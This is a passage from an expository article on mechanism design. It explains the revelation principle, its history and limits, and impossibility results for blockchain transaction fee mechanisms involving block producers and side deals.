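Theorists use the principle mainly to avoid examining every possible set of rules. By Myerson's lemma, no payment rule can make an auction truthful if it sells to the second-highest of three bidders. The revelation principle extends this result to other formats, including those with several rounds or with a strategy that tells buyers with higher valuations to bid less. If such a format were DSIC with some σ and gave the book to the person with the second-highest valuation whenever everyone followed σ, its wrapped version would be a truthful auction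 that sells to the second-highest report, which the lemma rules out.

By the same reasoning, if no truthful mechanism has a property X, then no DSIC mechanism has it either, provided that the wrapper preserves X. The wrapper always preserves who gets what and who pays what when bidders follow the recommended strategy. Other properties, such as a block producer's incentive to follow the rules, need checking.

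Bahrani and colleagues use this step to prove an impossibility theorem about fees. They first assume that σ is truthful, then conclude that the fees must be zero "on the range of σ". The qualification is necessary because the wrapped mechanism uses only bids that σ recommends, so a proof about it can't rule out positive fees for other bids.

The principle also shows that auctions with very different rules can charge the same prices. Suppose an auction is DSIC with σ, gives the book to whoever values it most when everyone follows σ, and charges the losers nothing. In the wrapped version, the highest report wins, so by Myerson's lemma the winner must pay the second-highest report. The wrapper does not change payments under recommended play, so Ana also pays $8 in the original auction, however complicated its bids are. Nisan combines the revelation principle with a more general result about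 payments to reach a similar conclusion for all mechanisms that maximize the participants' total value.

The Bayesian version of the revelation principle helps compare revenue across mechanisms. Nisan calculates that with two valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, first-price and second-price auctions both raise 1/3 on average. This is a case of the revenue equivalence principle. Under certain assumptions, two mechanisms that produce the same allocation in equilibrium raise the same expected revenue if, for each participant, there is some valuation at which the expected payment is the same in both. The proof first replaces both mechanisms with truthful ones so that they can be compared report by report.

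### Where the principle came from

The idea of composing a strategy with a set of rules appears in Gibbard's 1973 work on voting. Gibbard first proved that only trivial game forms can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players want, and then derived a result about voting from it. Vlek gives the formula that connects the two subjects:

v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)).

Here each Pₖ is a ranking of the possible outcomes, σₖ turns person k's ranking into an action, g is the game form that turns actions into an outcome, and v is the resulting voting scheme. This is the wrapper's formula with rankings in place of valuations. If σₖ always gives a dominant action, nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking to v.

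Dasgupta and colleagues stated the dominant-strategy version as a theorem in 1979 and proved it in a few lines. They concluded that a designer who accepts truth as one of possibly several dominant strategies "need never consider indirect mechanisms", in which participants submit something other than a description of themselves. They call a mechanism "straightforward" if truthful reporting is dominant, whereas Gibbard used the word for game forms with dominant strategies of any kind.

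They also showed that the shortcut fails for Nash equilibrium among people who know each other's preferences. In that setting, Ben's equilibrium action can depend on Ana's preferences as well as his own. A wrapper would have to use Ana's report to choose Ben's action, so Ana could change Ben's action by lying. The proof for dominant strategies holds everyone else's bids fixed while Ana considers lying, which is possible only because σ depends solely on the bidder's own valuation.

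Roger Myerson used the principle for bargaining in *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (1979) and for auctions in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981). In the second paper, he looked for the auction with the highest expected revenue, given the distribution of each bidder's valuation. The principle reduced the search from all possible formats, which nobody could list, to auctions in which truthful reporting is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

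Roughgarden explains that when all valuations come independently from the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition, the seller earns the most on average from a second-price auction with a reserve price. The reserve is the price that would raise the most on average from a single buyer. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reserve is 1/2 for any number of bidders. With two bidders, this reserve raises the seller's average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in this auction, although Myerson required only that it be best on average.

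## What to check before relying on the conversion

The wrapper preserves outcomes and bidders' incentives, but the conversion may lose other useful properties of the original mechanism. A designer who relies on one of these properties has to check that the converted mechanism still has it.

### Who applies the strategy?

In an ordinary auction, the seller can run the wrapper. On a blockchain, the block producer could be the one running it, and may have a reason to apply σ wrongly.

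Suppose the base-fee mechanism has a base fee of 20 and the producer has a cost of 2, both per unit of gas. If Ana reports 30, the wrapper should bid min{22, 30} = 22 for her. But if the producer does this calculation and writes only the result into the block, it could write 30 and collect a tip of 10 instead of 2. Nothing in the block would show that Ana should have paid 22.

Chung and colleagues solve this problem by having both the producer and the protocol apply σ. They call their result a static revelation principle, because it covers mechanisms in which users simply submit bids, without several rounds. The converted mechanism works as follows:

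1. Users report their valuations.
2. The producer applies σ to the reports and works out which of the resulting bids the original rules would select.
3. The producer puts the corresponding reports, not the bids, into the block.
4. The protocol applies σ to every report in the block. It then uses the original rules to decide which transactions go through, what their creators pay and what the producer receives.

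In the example, the block contains Ana's report of 30, and the protocol turns it into a bid of 22. The producer can still leave out her report or add fake ones, but it can't change the bid the protocol computes from her report.

The proof that the producer still has no reason to cheat resembles the proof for bidders. Suppose the producer could earn more in the converted mechanism by building a different block of reports. Applying σ to those reports gives a block of bids that the producer could have built in the original mechanism for the same revenue. The producer can therefore gain by cheating in the converted mechanism only if it could already do so in the original.

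The theorem says that if the original mechanism has all three of the following properties, the converted one has them too, with truthful reporting as the recommended strategy:

- The recommended bid is dominant for users.
- The producer can't gain by departing from the selection rule or adding fake transactions.
- The producer and a group of up to c users can't gain by departing from the recommended behaviour together, for a given number c.

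The theorem also requires that σ never make a user pay more than their valuation. The conversion preserves good incentives for producers but does not create them, so a producer who can profit from fake bids in the original mechanism may still be able to after the conversion.

If a strategy submits several bids per user, the block producer must also record which bids were selected. Suppose σ turns Ana's report of 10 into a real bid of 10 and a fake bid of 0, and the original rules select only the real one. Her report alone doesn't show which bid was selected, so the producer attaches a note listing the selected bids. If the note lists a bid that σ would not have produced, the protocol treats the block as invalid, so no transaction goes through and the producer earns nothing.

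### Does the mechanism still resist side deals?

Producers and users can also make private agreements. Suppose a protocol runs a first-price auction and destroys half of each winning bid. Ana bids 8 for a place worth 10 to her, so the protocol destroys 4 and the producer keeps 4. If she instead bids 1 in the auction and pays the producer another 5 privately, she spends 6 and the producer receives 5.50. Both are better off because the protocol destroys only 0.50.

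Roughgarden calls a mechanism OCA-proof, where OCA stands for "off-chain agreement", if some bidding rule gives the producer and all the users a joint gain that no side deal among them can increase. Each user must be able to apply the rule using only their own valuation, and the rule must never make them pay more than that valuation. The joint gain is the total value of the included transactions, minus the money destroyed and the producer's costs. Payments from users to the producer cancel out because they stay within the group.

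This joint rule can differ from the recommended strategy σ. The definition allows this so that it also covers first-price auctions, which have no dominant strategy. But a mechanism can then have one strategy that is dominant for each user and another that is best for the group.

Chung and colleagues constructed a deliberately artificial mechanism of this kind. Places in the block are free, and the producer earns nothing. There are k places, and the selection rule has two parts:

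- If nobody bids below 1, the k highest bids get in.
- If anybody bids below 1, only bids below 1 are eligible. The producer includes all of them if they fit and otherwise draws k of them at random.

The recommended bid is 1/(v + 2), which is at most 1/2, while the joint rule is to bid v + 1, which is at least 1. Users can therefore use the size of their bids to signal whether they are acting individually or as a group.

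Suppose there are two places, and Ana, Ben and Cleo value a place at 10, 8 and 3. If they follow the recommendation, they bid 1/12, 1/10 and 1/5, and the producer draws two of them at random. Each has a 2/3 chance of getting a place, so their joint gain averages 2/3 × 21 = 14. If they follow the joint rule, they bid 11, 9 and 4. Ana and Ben get the places, and the joint gain is 18.

The mechanism meets all three requirements:

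- **The recommended bid is dominant.** If someone else bids below 1, Ana has no chance unless she does too. If nobody else does, a bid below 1 gets her in for certain. The rules treat all bids below 1 alike, so 1/12 is as good as any other.
- **The producer has no reason to cheat,** because every block earns it nothing.
- **The mechanism is OCA-proof.** When everyone follows the joint rule, the places go to the users who value them most and the protocol destroys no money, so no side deal can do better.

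The joint rule tells people to bid more than their valuations, but it satisfies Roughgarden's condition because nobody pays anything. Chung and colleagues also summarize that condition more strictly, saying that the bid itself can't exceed the valuation, and the example doesn't meet that version.

Wrapping the mechanism turns every report into a bid of at most 1/2, so the highest bids never get priority and every crowded block becomes a lottery. Truthful reporting is dominant and the producer still earns nothing, but a side deal is now worthwhile. Cleo expects to gain 2/3 × 3 = 2 from the lottery, so she would withdraw for 2.50. If she did, Ana's expected gain would rise from about 6.67 to 10 and Ben's from about 5.33 to 8, so they could pay Cleo and still have money left for the producer.

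No individual rule can replace this deal. With two places, Cleo should get one if the other valuations are 1 and 2 but not if they are 10 and 8, and a rule based only on her own valuation can't distinguish these cases. In the unwrapped mechanism, the joint rule avoided this problem by using bids above 1 to rank the users. The wrapper never submits such bids because σ never outputs them.

The static revelation principle preserves resistance to collusion when the benchmark is σ itself. Before converting a mechanism, a designer should therefore check whether its resistance to collusion depends on a strategy other than σ.

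### Why no truthful mechanism can replace the free one

A different conversion wouldn't solve the problem. Chung and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.9 that if block space is limited, a truthful mechanism can give users a dominant bid, give the producer no reason to cheat, and be OCA-proof only if it never lets a transaction through. The theorem covers randomized mechanisms.

The main argument is easier to follow if the joint rule is also truthful. Suppose a mechanism with two places per block had all three properties.

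1. If three users compete and one values a place less than the other two do, that user has no chance of getting in. Otherwise, there would be a block that included this user and left out someone with a higher valuation. The group could gain by having the excluded user submit the lower bid and take the place.
2. Changing the bids of users who have no chance doesn't change the users' total gain. The producer can replace such bids with fake ones for free, so if some of them raised its revenue, it would add them. The group could do the same if they raised the joint gain. The revenue and the joint gain therefore stay the same, and so does the difference between them, which is the users' share.
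3. Suppose the reports are 10, 10 and 3. The third user has no chance, and by step 2, the total gain would be the same if that user had reported 9.99. But then neither of the others could report less than 9.99 and still have a chance. By Myerson's lemma, they must pay at least 9.99 on average when they get in, so each gains at most 0.01. The same argument works for 9.999 and so on, so their gain must be zero.
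4. Lower the second report from 10 to 8. A user who gains nothing at 10 can't have any chance of getting in with a lower report, or somebody with a valuation of 10 would make that report and gain. So when the reports are 10, 8 and 3, only the user who reports 10 has a chance. Replacing 8 and 3 with 9.99 and 9.98 shows that this user gains nothing either.
5. By step 2, this remains true if the other two users leave. A lone user with a valuation of 10 therefore gains nothing from a truthful report, even though the block has two empty places. If a report of 5 also has some chance of getting in, the user would pay at most 5 and gain by making it. Truthful reporting is therefore not dominant, which contradicts the assumption.

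The last step requires valuations high enough for a lone report to have some chance of inclusion. Such valuations exist if the mechanism ever includes anyone. If they didn't, a user with a very valuable transaction could raise the joint gain by copying a set of bids that does get something included, using fake bids for the rest.

The full proof allows the joint rule to be any function of a user's valuation and applies the same steps to the bids this function produces. Because the mechanism is truthful, each bid is also the truthful report of someone whose valuation equals that bid, so Myerson's lemma applies to it. Chung and colleagues show that the function must be strictly increasing for high valuations. An increasing function is continuous at some point in every interval, and near such a point the bids can be as close together as step 3 requires.

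This argument doesn't apply to the free mechanism, because raising a bid from below 1 to above 1 can lower the user's chance of getting in. Myerson's lemma rules that out in a truthful mechanism.

The assumptions about the producer and the block size are both necessary. A second-price auction that destroys no money can have a dominant bid and be OCA-proof, but the producer can profit by adding a fake bid. With unlimited space, a posted price has all three properties if the protocol destroys the payments. The theorem also depends on the joint rule giving each user one bid based only on that user's valuation. If users could coordinate their bids, a posted price with a random draw would have all three properties even with limited space, because only the users with the highest valuations would enter the draw.

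The same conflict arises in a less artificial setting with Ethereum's mechanisms. Suppose the base fee is 20, the producer's cost is 2, and a block has two places. A place is worth 30 to Ana, 25 to Ben and 28 to Cleo. In the tipless mechanism with a fixed tip of 2, all three are eligible at a price of 22, and the producer must ignore their caps. If the tie-breaking rule picks Ben and Cleo, their joint gain is 3 + 6 = 9, whereas Ana and Cleo would gain 8 + 6 = 14. Ana could pay Ben 4 to withdraw. Ben would be better off by 1 and Ana by 4, and they could share some of this with Cleo and the producer.

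Roughgarden shows that the tipless mechanism is OCA-proof when all eligible transactions fit into the block and the fixed tip equals the producer's cost, but not generally when they don't all fit. The base-fee mechanism is OCA-proof in both cases. Under one suitable joint rule, each user bids 22 plus half of any value above 22. Ana, Ben and Cleo would bid 26, 23.50 and 25, so the producer would include Ana and Cleo. Converting the base-fee mechanism into the tipless one replaces all three bids with 22. In a crowded block, this conversion gives users a dominant bid but removes the mechanism's protection against side deals.

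### How much must bidders report?

For a single item, a bidder's valuation is one number, which is easy to report. The conversion can require much more work when bidders have many valuations and would report only a few of them in the original mechanism.

Suppose a dealer has 1,024 different books and will auction whichever one Ana names. Ana wants only one of them, while Ben has a separate valuation for each. Ana names a book, which takes ten bits, and then both submit sealed bids for it in a second-price auction. Ana's dominant strategy is to name the book she wants and bid her valuation, and Ben's is to bid his valuation for whichever book she names. A wrapper that collects all reports at the start would need 1,024 valuations from Ben but would use only one.

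Learning a valuation can also take a lot of effort. Ana can accept or decline a posted price of $6 by deciding only whether the book is worth at least $6 to her, but she has to settle on a figure to report her valuation.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, showed that multi-step mechanisms can reduce exponential communication and computation to linear. They also questioned the preference for truthful mechanisms. In some settings, the best truthful mechanism requires the designer to solve a problem too hard to compute in practice. A non-truthful mechanism can pass that problem to a bidder. The result is as good as under the truthful mechanism if the bidder can solve the problem, and better for the designer if the bidder can't.

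A long report may be unavoidable. If a seller offers 20 items and bidders can assign any value to each combination, a full report contains 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers. Nisan and Segal (2005), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that finds the most valuable way to divide items between two such bidders must reveal a price for every combination. In the worst case, step-by-step bidding therefore also takes exponentially long.

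In *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021) compared three tasks: finding the desired outcome when everyone is honest, making honesty an ex post equilibrium, and making honesty a dominant strategy. They found that each task can require exponentially more communication than the one before it, even with two participants.

In their example for the first gap, Ana has a short piece of information that points to one of Ben's n yes-or-no answers. To find the outcome, Ana sends her information and Ben looks up that answer, which takes on the order of log n bits. But the payments that would make Ana honest depend on so many of Ben's answers that any ex post mechanism needs on the order of n bits. In a different example, which separates ex post equilibrium from dominance, the ex post version takes C bits and every dominant-strategy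 version takes a number of bits exponential in C.

Converting an ex post incentive compatible mechanism into a dominant-strategy one increases communication at most exponentially, because any conversation can be replaced by a single round of sealed messages with at most that increase in length, and in a single round the two properties are the same. Rubinstein and colleagues' examples show that the exponential increase is sometimes unavoidable.

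Dobzinski and colleagues found similar gaps in two standard types of auction, even with only two bidders. Their results apply to mechanisms that always find the allocation with the highest total value and charge nothing to a bidder who wins nothing.

| Auction with m items | Ex post equilibrium | Dominant strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items, each extra one worth less to a bidder | Polynomial in log m | At least on the order of m log m |
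| Different items that are gross substitutes | Polynomial in m | Exponential in m |

Items are gross substitutes if a rise in the price of one never makes a bidder want less of another. With a million identical items, log₂ m is about 20 and m log₂ m is about 20 million. These figures show only the rough scale, because the bounds leave out constants and the exact powers.

These results assume that everyone sees all messages, so bidders can react to each other in the ways that break dominance in the serial second-price auction. Dobzinski and colleagues note that private channels to the auctioneer would relax this assumption if bidders trust the auctioneer not to leak their messages. They leave open how much such channels would help.

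A designer who accepts a slightly worse allocation may avoid the extra communication. For identical items, Dobzinski and colleagues give a dominant-strategy mechanism that gets within any chosen percentage of the highest total value. The number of questions bidders must answer grows only polynomially in the number of bidders, log m and the precision required. For different items with unrestricted valuations, they prove that no deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee much more than 1/m of the highest total value. A randomized mechanism guarantees on the order of 1/√m.

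### Could bidders settle on a different equilibrium?

Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the wrapped mechanism, but there may be others. Suppose Cleo, who values the book at $3, bids $500 in a second-price auction, and Ana and Ben bid zero. Cleo gets the book for nothing, and anyone who outbid her would have to pay $500. Nobody can gain by changing only their own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the book goes to the person who values it least.

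Ana and Ben have little reason to cooperate, since bidding their valuations would never leave them worse off and might win them the book if Cleo changed her mind. But *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information* (Repullo, 1985) constructs a mechanism whose wrapped version has an unwanted equilibrium in dominant strategies.

His example has four possible outcomes: a, b, c and d. Ana and Ben each have a private type, either low or high. The table shows how much each type values each outcome.

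| Type | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, low | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ana, high | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben, low | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben, high | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The planner wants outcome a when both are low, b when only Ben is high, c when only Ana is high, and d when both are high. In the original mechanism, Ana and Ben can each choose "low", "high" or "other", and their choices lead to these outcomes:

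| Ana's choice | Ben chooses "low" | Ben chooses "high" | Ben chooses "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "low" | a | b | b |
| "high" | c | d | c |
| "other" | c | b | a |

Suppose Ana's type is low. She gets 2 if Ben chooses "low" and 4 if he chooses "high", whatever she does. Her choice matters only if he chooses "other", because "low" then gives her 4 and anything else gives her 2. So "low" is her only dominant choice. For both participants and both types, the only dominant choice is the one that matches the type.

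The recommended strategy never uses "other", so the wrapper removes it. A low Ana now gets the same utility from either report, so falsely reporting "high" is also dominant for her. The same is true of a low Ben. If both are low and both report "high", the outcome is d instead of a. They have a reason to coordinate on this, since d gives each of them 4 and a gives each 2.

Repullo proved that every Nash equilibrium outcome of the wrapped mechanism is also a Nash equilibrium outcome of the original, and that the same holds for Bayesian equilibria, so the conversion never creates such outcomes by itself. In this example, the original mechanism already has a Nash equilibrium in which a low Ana and a low Ben both choose "high". The conversion does make this equilibrium more plausible, because it removes the risk that a low Ana who chooses "high" will do worse if Ben chooses "other".

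How much this matters depends on what people do when they are indifferent. Dasgupta and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect them to tell the truth. Conitzer similarly suggests in the thesis chapter *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Mechanism Design* that truthful reporting may be the most natural equilibrium. That is plausible when lying brings no benefit, but less so in Repullo's example, where both participants gain if they lie together. Repullo concluded that planners should check every Nash or Bayesian equilibrium, not just the dominant strategies.

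A stricter goal is full implementation, which Maskin and Sjostrom's *Implementation Theory* defines as an exact match between a mechanism's equilibrium outcomes and the outcomes the planner wants. Palfrey and Srivastava showed in 1989 that with private valuations, every incentive-compatible allocation rule has a mechanism whose only equilibrium outcome is the one the rule prescribes, as long as people avoid weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

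Repullo's original mechanism shows why that condition helps. When Ana's type is low, "high" is weakly dominated because of what happens if Ben chooses "other", so ruling out weakly dominated choices also rules out the unwanted outcome. In the wrapped version, her two reports always give her the same utility, so the condition rules out neither. It can therefore be useful to keep an option that nobody should choose, such as "other".

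The problem is harder when valuations are interdependent. Palfrey and Srivastava's result holds much less generally under common values, and Chung and Ely found that the generalized Vickrey auction has many equilibria, many of which give items to the wrong bidders.

### Who learns the valuations?

The conversion can also require bidders to disclose more. If the recommended bid is half the valuation, the seller can already infer from Ana's $5 bid that she values the book at $10, so a report of $10 adds no information. But if the recommended bid is min{v, 22} and Ana values the book at $30, the seller can infer from her $22 bid only that her valuation is at least $22, whereas a truthful report gives the exact figure. In a single round of bidding, the wrapper receives more information than the original mechanism exactly when σ recommends the same bid for different valuations.

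Bidders can also keep information private in an auction with several rounds. When the price rises until one bidder is left, Ana wins as soon as Ben drops out at $8, and nobody learns that she would have paid $10. With a wrapper, she has to report the $10 figure at the start. Conitzer compares the wrapper to eBay's proxy agents, which bid on a buyer's behalf and so must be given the buyer's maximum.

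Disclosure can undermine the incentive to report truthfully. Suppose Ana will want a second copy next month, and the seller plans to charge her then whatever she reports today. If Ben bids $8, she can report $8.01 today, still win, and pay less next month than if she had reported $10. If Ben bids $9, the same report loses the auction. Her best report now depends on Ben's bid, so truthful reporting is no longer dominant. The proof for the wrapper covers only her utility from today's auction.

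A seller can promise to delete the reports, but this is difficult on a blockchain. In the static revelation principle, the protocol guards against a dishonest producer by checking its work against the original reports. The block therefore has to contain those reports, which makes the valuations of everyone included public.

Users of the tipless mechanism can avoid some of this disclosure. At a price of 22, Ana gets the same result in that block with a cap of 22 as with a cap of 30, so she can keep her valuation private. But if she misses the block and the base fee rises, a cap of 22 will be too low for the next one.

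## What the requirement rules out, and what to do when it cannot be met

The revelation principle converts a DSIC mechanism into a truthful one, but for many tasks no DSIC mechanism exists. To prove this for a given task, it is enough to rule out truthful mechanisms. The best-known result of this kind is about voting.

### Voting without money

Five members of a book club each vote for an atlas, a biography or a novel. The book with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to whichever comes first in the alphabet. Ana likes the novel best and the atlas least. If the others cast two votes for the atlas and two for the biography, she should vote for the biography, because otherwise the atlas wins. If they cast two for the atlas and two for the novel, she should vote for the novel. No vote is best in both cases, so she has no dominant strategy.

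A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that honest voting is always safe only under trivial rules. Nisan gives a precise version. Suppose a rule uses no randomness, picks one alternative on the basis of the voters' rankings, and meets three conditions:

- Voters may rank the alternatives in any order.
- There are at least three alternatives, and each of them wins for some combination of rankings.
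- No voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking.

Then the rule is a dictatorship, which means that it always picks the favourite of one particular voter.

If the club chooses between only two books, majority voting is truthful, because a vote for the book you like less can only help that book win. The same is true if the list includes a third book that the rule never picks. The club could also get truthful votes by drawing one ballot from a hat and reading that member's favorite, though this is not an attractive option.

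Nisan derives the theorem from Arrow's theorem, an older result about combining individual rankings into a group ranking. Moving two books to the top of every ballot and checking which one wins gives the group's order for those two. If the voting rule is truthful, these comparisons produce a consistent group ranking. That ranking places one book above another whenever every voter does, and its order for any two books depends only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, only a dictator's own ranking has these properties.

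The theorem doesn't apply to auctions, even though they have far more than three possible outcomes, because there are some rankings of those outcomes that no bidder would hold. Nobody would rather pay $8 for the book than $6, and Ana doesn't care what Ben pays.

Money also lets a mechanism take account of how strongly people want something. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others. Ana's utility is the total value of the chosen outcome minus an amount she can't influence, so she wants the mechanism to find the true maximum. In the book auction, Ben would get the book without her, and it is worth $8 to him, so she pays $8.

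Truthful rules are possible even without money under some restrictions on preferences. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a room, and each wants the temperature as close as possible to their own ideal: 18 degrees for Ana, 20 for Ben and 23 for Cleo. If they report truthfully and the rule picks the middle report, the room is set to 20. Cleo wants it warmer, but reporting 30 wouldn't raise the temperature, and reporting below 20 would lower it. The theorem doesn't apply because nobody with such preferences would rank both 18 and 23 above 20.

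### Efficiency without a balanced budget

Payments also create a problem if the participants have no seller to collect or supply the money. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering buying a $12 book to share, and sharing it is worth $10 to Ana and $8 to Ben. They should buy it whenever their valuations add up to more than $12. The VCG mechanism charges each of them the part of the price that the other's valuation doesn't cover, so Ana pays 12 − 8 = $4 and Ben pays 12 − 10 = $2. Neither can pay less by understating their valuation, but someone else has to supply the remaining $6.

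Different payments don't help, because Green and Laffont proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (1977) that if the possible preferences are varied enough, every efficient truthful mechanism uses these payments plus charges that don't depend on the payer's own report. Holmstrom (1979) extended this result to any set of preferences in which each can be smoothly changed into any other without leaving the set.

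Let A(8) and A(1) be Ana's extra charge when Ben's valuation is $8 or $1, and let B(10) and B(1) be Ben's extra charge when Ana's valuation is $10 or $1. To balance the budget, the payments must add up to $12 if they buy the book and to zero if they don't.

| Ana's valuation | Ben's valuation | Buy? | Condition for a balanced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8 | Yes | 6 + A(8) + B(10) = 12 |
| $10 | $1 | No | A(1) + B(10) = 0 |
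| $1 | $8 | No | A(8) + B(1) = 0 |
| $1 | $1 | No | A(1) + B(1) = 0 |

The four charges must add up to 6 to satisfy the top and bottom rows, but to 0 to satisfy the two middle rows, so no choice of charges balances the budget in all four cases.

Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal Private Good Allocation*, credit Green and Laffont with the general result that dominant-strategy mechanisms can't usually be both efficient and budget-balanced. Drexl and Kleiner therefore ask which property to give up, and count any money that leaves the group as a loss. For trade between one buyer and one seller, they find that a posted price is optimal for any distribution of valuations.

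Suppose Ben owns a book that he values at $8, and Ana values it at $10. Under VCG, Ana pays $8 and Ben receives $10, so the trade needs a $2 subsidy. At a posted price of $9, both accept and no subsidy is needed. But if Ben valued the book at $4 and Ana at $7, she would reject the $9 price, and Ben would keep the book even though Ana values it more.

### When the block producer has interests of its own

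On a blockchain, the rules also have to give the block producer a reason to follow them. This is harder when the producer can profit from a block's contents. For example, if a user's trade moves the price on an automated exchange, the producer can insert its own trade right after it and profit from the gap between that price and prices elsewhere. Bahrani and colleagues call producers with such interests "active" and those that care only about fees "passive".

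An active producer tries to maximize its private value for the block, plus the fees it collects, minus the amount the protocol destroys. A mechanism is incentive-compatible for block producers if, whatever the producer's private values, its selection rule picks a block that maximizes this sum and breaks ties in a fixed order.

By Theorem 3.1, a mechanism that meets this condition and is DSIC with σ charges nothing on the range of σ. Users who follow the recommended strategy therefore pay nothing, whether or not they are included. When producers are passive, however, the tipless mechanism meets both conditions and charges users a positive price.

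The proof is by contradiction. To illustrate it, suppose a tipless mechanism has a base fee of 5 and room for everyone. Ana reports 10 and Ben reports 8, so both get in and pay 5.

1. Wrap the mechanism so that truthful reporting is dominant. This is where the revelation principle enters.
2. Suppose that someone pays a positive fee. Here, Ana pays 5 in a block B that contains her transaction and Ben's.
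3. Lower Ana's report to 0 and leave Ben's alone. Let P be the sum of the original reports, and Q the amount the protocol would destroy for block B after this change. Here P = 18 and Q = 10.
4. Replace the producer with one that gains much more from the transactions in B. The gain from each must rise by more than P + Q, and the gain from any other transaction must be zero. Here, a gain of 30 each for Ana's and Ben's is enough.
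5. The new producer includes everything in B. Dropping a transaction would cost it more than 28, while a different block could bring at most 18 more in fees and save at most 10 in destroyed money.
6. Ana therefore gets in with a report of 0. Since nobody pays more than their bid, she pays nothing. Truthful reporting has to serve her at least as well, so she must also get in free when she reports 10 to this producer.
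7. But if Ana reports 10, the new producer again picks B. The old producer already preferred B, and the change in private gains favours B at least as much as any other block. The fee depends only on the block and the reports, so Ana pays 5, which contradicts step 6.

The large gains in step 4 make the proof work for any fee rule. In the tipless mechanism, a private gain of just over 5 from Ana's transaction would be enough to get it into the block with a report of 0. The proof works even when all the transactions fit into the block, so the conflict doesn't come from crowding.

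Bahrani and colleagues then show that a mechanism with no fees can waste block space on a low-value transaction. Suppose the block has room for one transaction. Cleo's would bring the producer slightly more than the amount the protocol destroys, and Ana's would bring it nothing, so the producer picks Cleo's. If Ana could get her transaction included by reporting a higher valuation, she would always do so, because inclusion is free. A truthful mechanism therefore can't include her transaction because of her report, even if it is worth a million to her and Cleo's is worth only 3 to Cleo.

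Therefore, no mechanism that meets both conditions can guarantee any fixed share of the highest total value. A guarantee is possible if the producer's stakes are comparable to the users'. For example, if the producer values its favourite block at least a quarter as much as users value the block that is best for them, a free mechanism secures at least a fifth of the highest total value.

### How far the existing designs fall short

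The theorem rules out exact dominance, but the loss may be small. Theorem 3.4 measures it for a tipless mechanism in which the producer chooses the block that is most profitable for it overall. For each transaction, let ν be the most that its inclusion could add to the producer's private value for any block. If r is the base fee and s the transaction's size, the recommended bid is σ(v) = min{v, r · s}. Provided that taking a transaction out of a permissible block always leaves a permissible block:

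- A bid above σ(v) never does better than σ(v).
- A bid below σ(v) − ν never gets in, because the producer would have to cover a shortfall larger than anything it could gain.

A user can therefore gain at most ν by deviating from the recommended bid. Suppose the price is 5, Ana's valuation is 10 and ν is 3. She might be included with a bid of 2 and save 3, but no lower bid can succeed. If the producer's actual gain is only 1, a bid of 2 fails and she loses the utility of 5 she would have had by following σ.

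This bound applies to each user separately. A plain payment from one person to another usually gives the producer nothing to exploit, so ν is zero and the recommended bid is dominant, whatever other transactions are waiting. A trader on an exchange may face a large ν and has to estimate it. The same bounds hold for the base-fee mechanism when the block isn't crowded.

### When block space is limited

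Even passive producers cause a conflict once places run out. Chung and colleagues call a mechanism global side-contract-proof if the producer and all the users can't do better together than by following the recommended behaviour. Unlike OCA-proofness, this property is measured against σ itself, so the static revelation principle applies and a proof for truthful mechanisms covers all the others.

Theorem 4.3 concerns mechanisms that use no randomness. If space is limited and the mechanism ever lets a transaction through, it can't give users a dominant bid, give the producer no reason to cheat and also be global side-contract-proof. The argument is short:

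1. The highest bids must win. If Ben got a place with a bid of 8 while Ana missed out with 10, they could swap bids and raise the joint gain by 2.
2. The amount destroyed can depend only on the number of winners. If two blocks had the same number of winners but one destroyed less money, the group would always build the cheaper one, with fake bids where necessary.
3. Let m be the largest number of winners the mechanism ever allows. If more than m users have high enough valuations, exactly m of them must win. Otherwise, the group could gain by copying a block with m winners.
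4. By Myerson's lemma, each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is the highest losing valuation.
5. The producer can add a fake bid just above that valuation. Every winner then pays more, and by step 2 the protocol destroys no more than before, so the producer keeps the increase.

Suppose there are two places and three bidders, with valuations of 100, 80 and 30. The two winners each pay 30. A fake bid of 79 raises the price to 79 each, so the producer gains 98. If space is unlimited, there may be no largest number of winners, so the argument fails at step 3.

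Chung and colleagues also prove the result for randomized mechanisms. Earlier, Chung and Shi showed that the condition on the producer's honesty is unnecessary if the mechanism must resist private deals between the producer and even a single user, including deals at other users' expense.

In *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Gafni and Yaish (2024) worked out which deterministic mechanisms meet each pair of requirements when a block holds one transaction. An OCA-proof mechanism that gives users a dominant bid is a second-price auction with a reserve price that the protocol destroys. In an OCA-proof mechanism that gives the producer no reason to cheat, the winner's payment depends only on the winner's own bid, as in a first-price auction. The only mechanism in both families never includes a transaction.

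Gafni and Yaish proved that no randomized mechanism can guarantee more than 84.2% of the maximum joint gain. Chung and colleagues' theorem on truthful mechanisms and OCA-proofness lowers this bound to zero, at least for rules that ignore bidders' identities except to break ties.

These proofs allow arbitrarily high valuations. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025) constructs randomized mechanisms for blocks of limited size that resist collusion by the producer and all the users, and also pay the producer. The construction requires valuations to have a maximum and the rules to use the distribution of valuations.

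### Several producers, and threats outside the protocol

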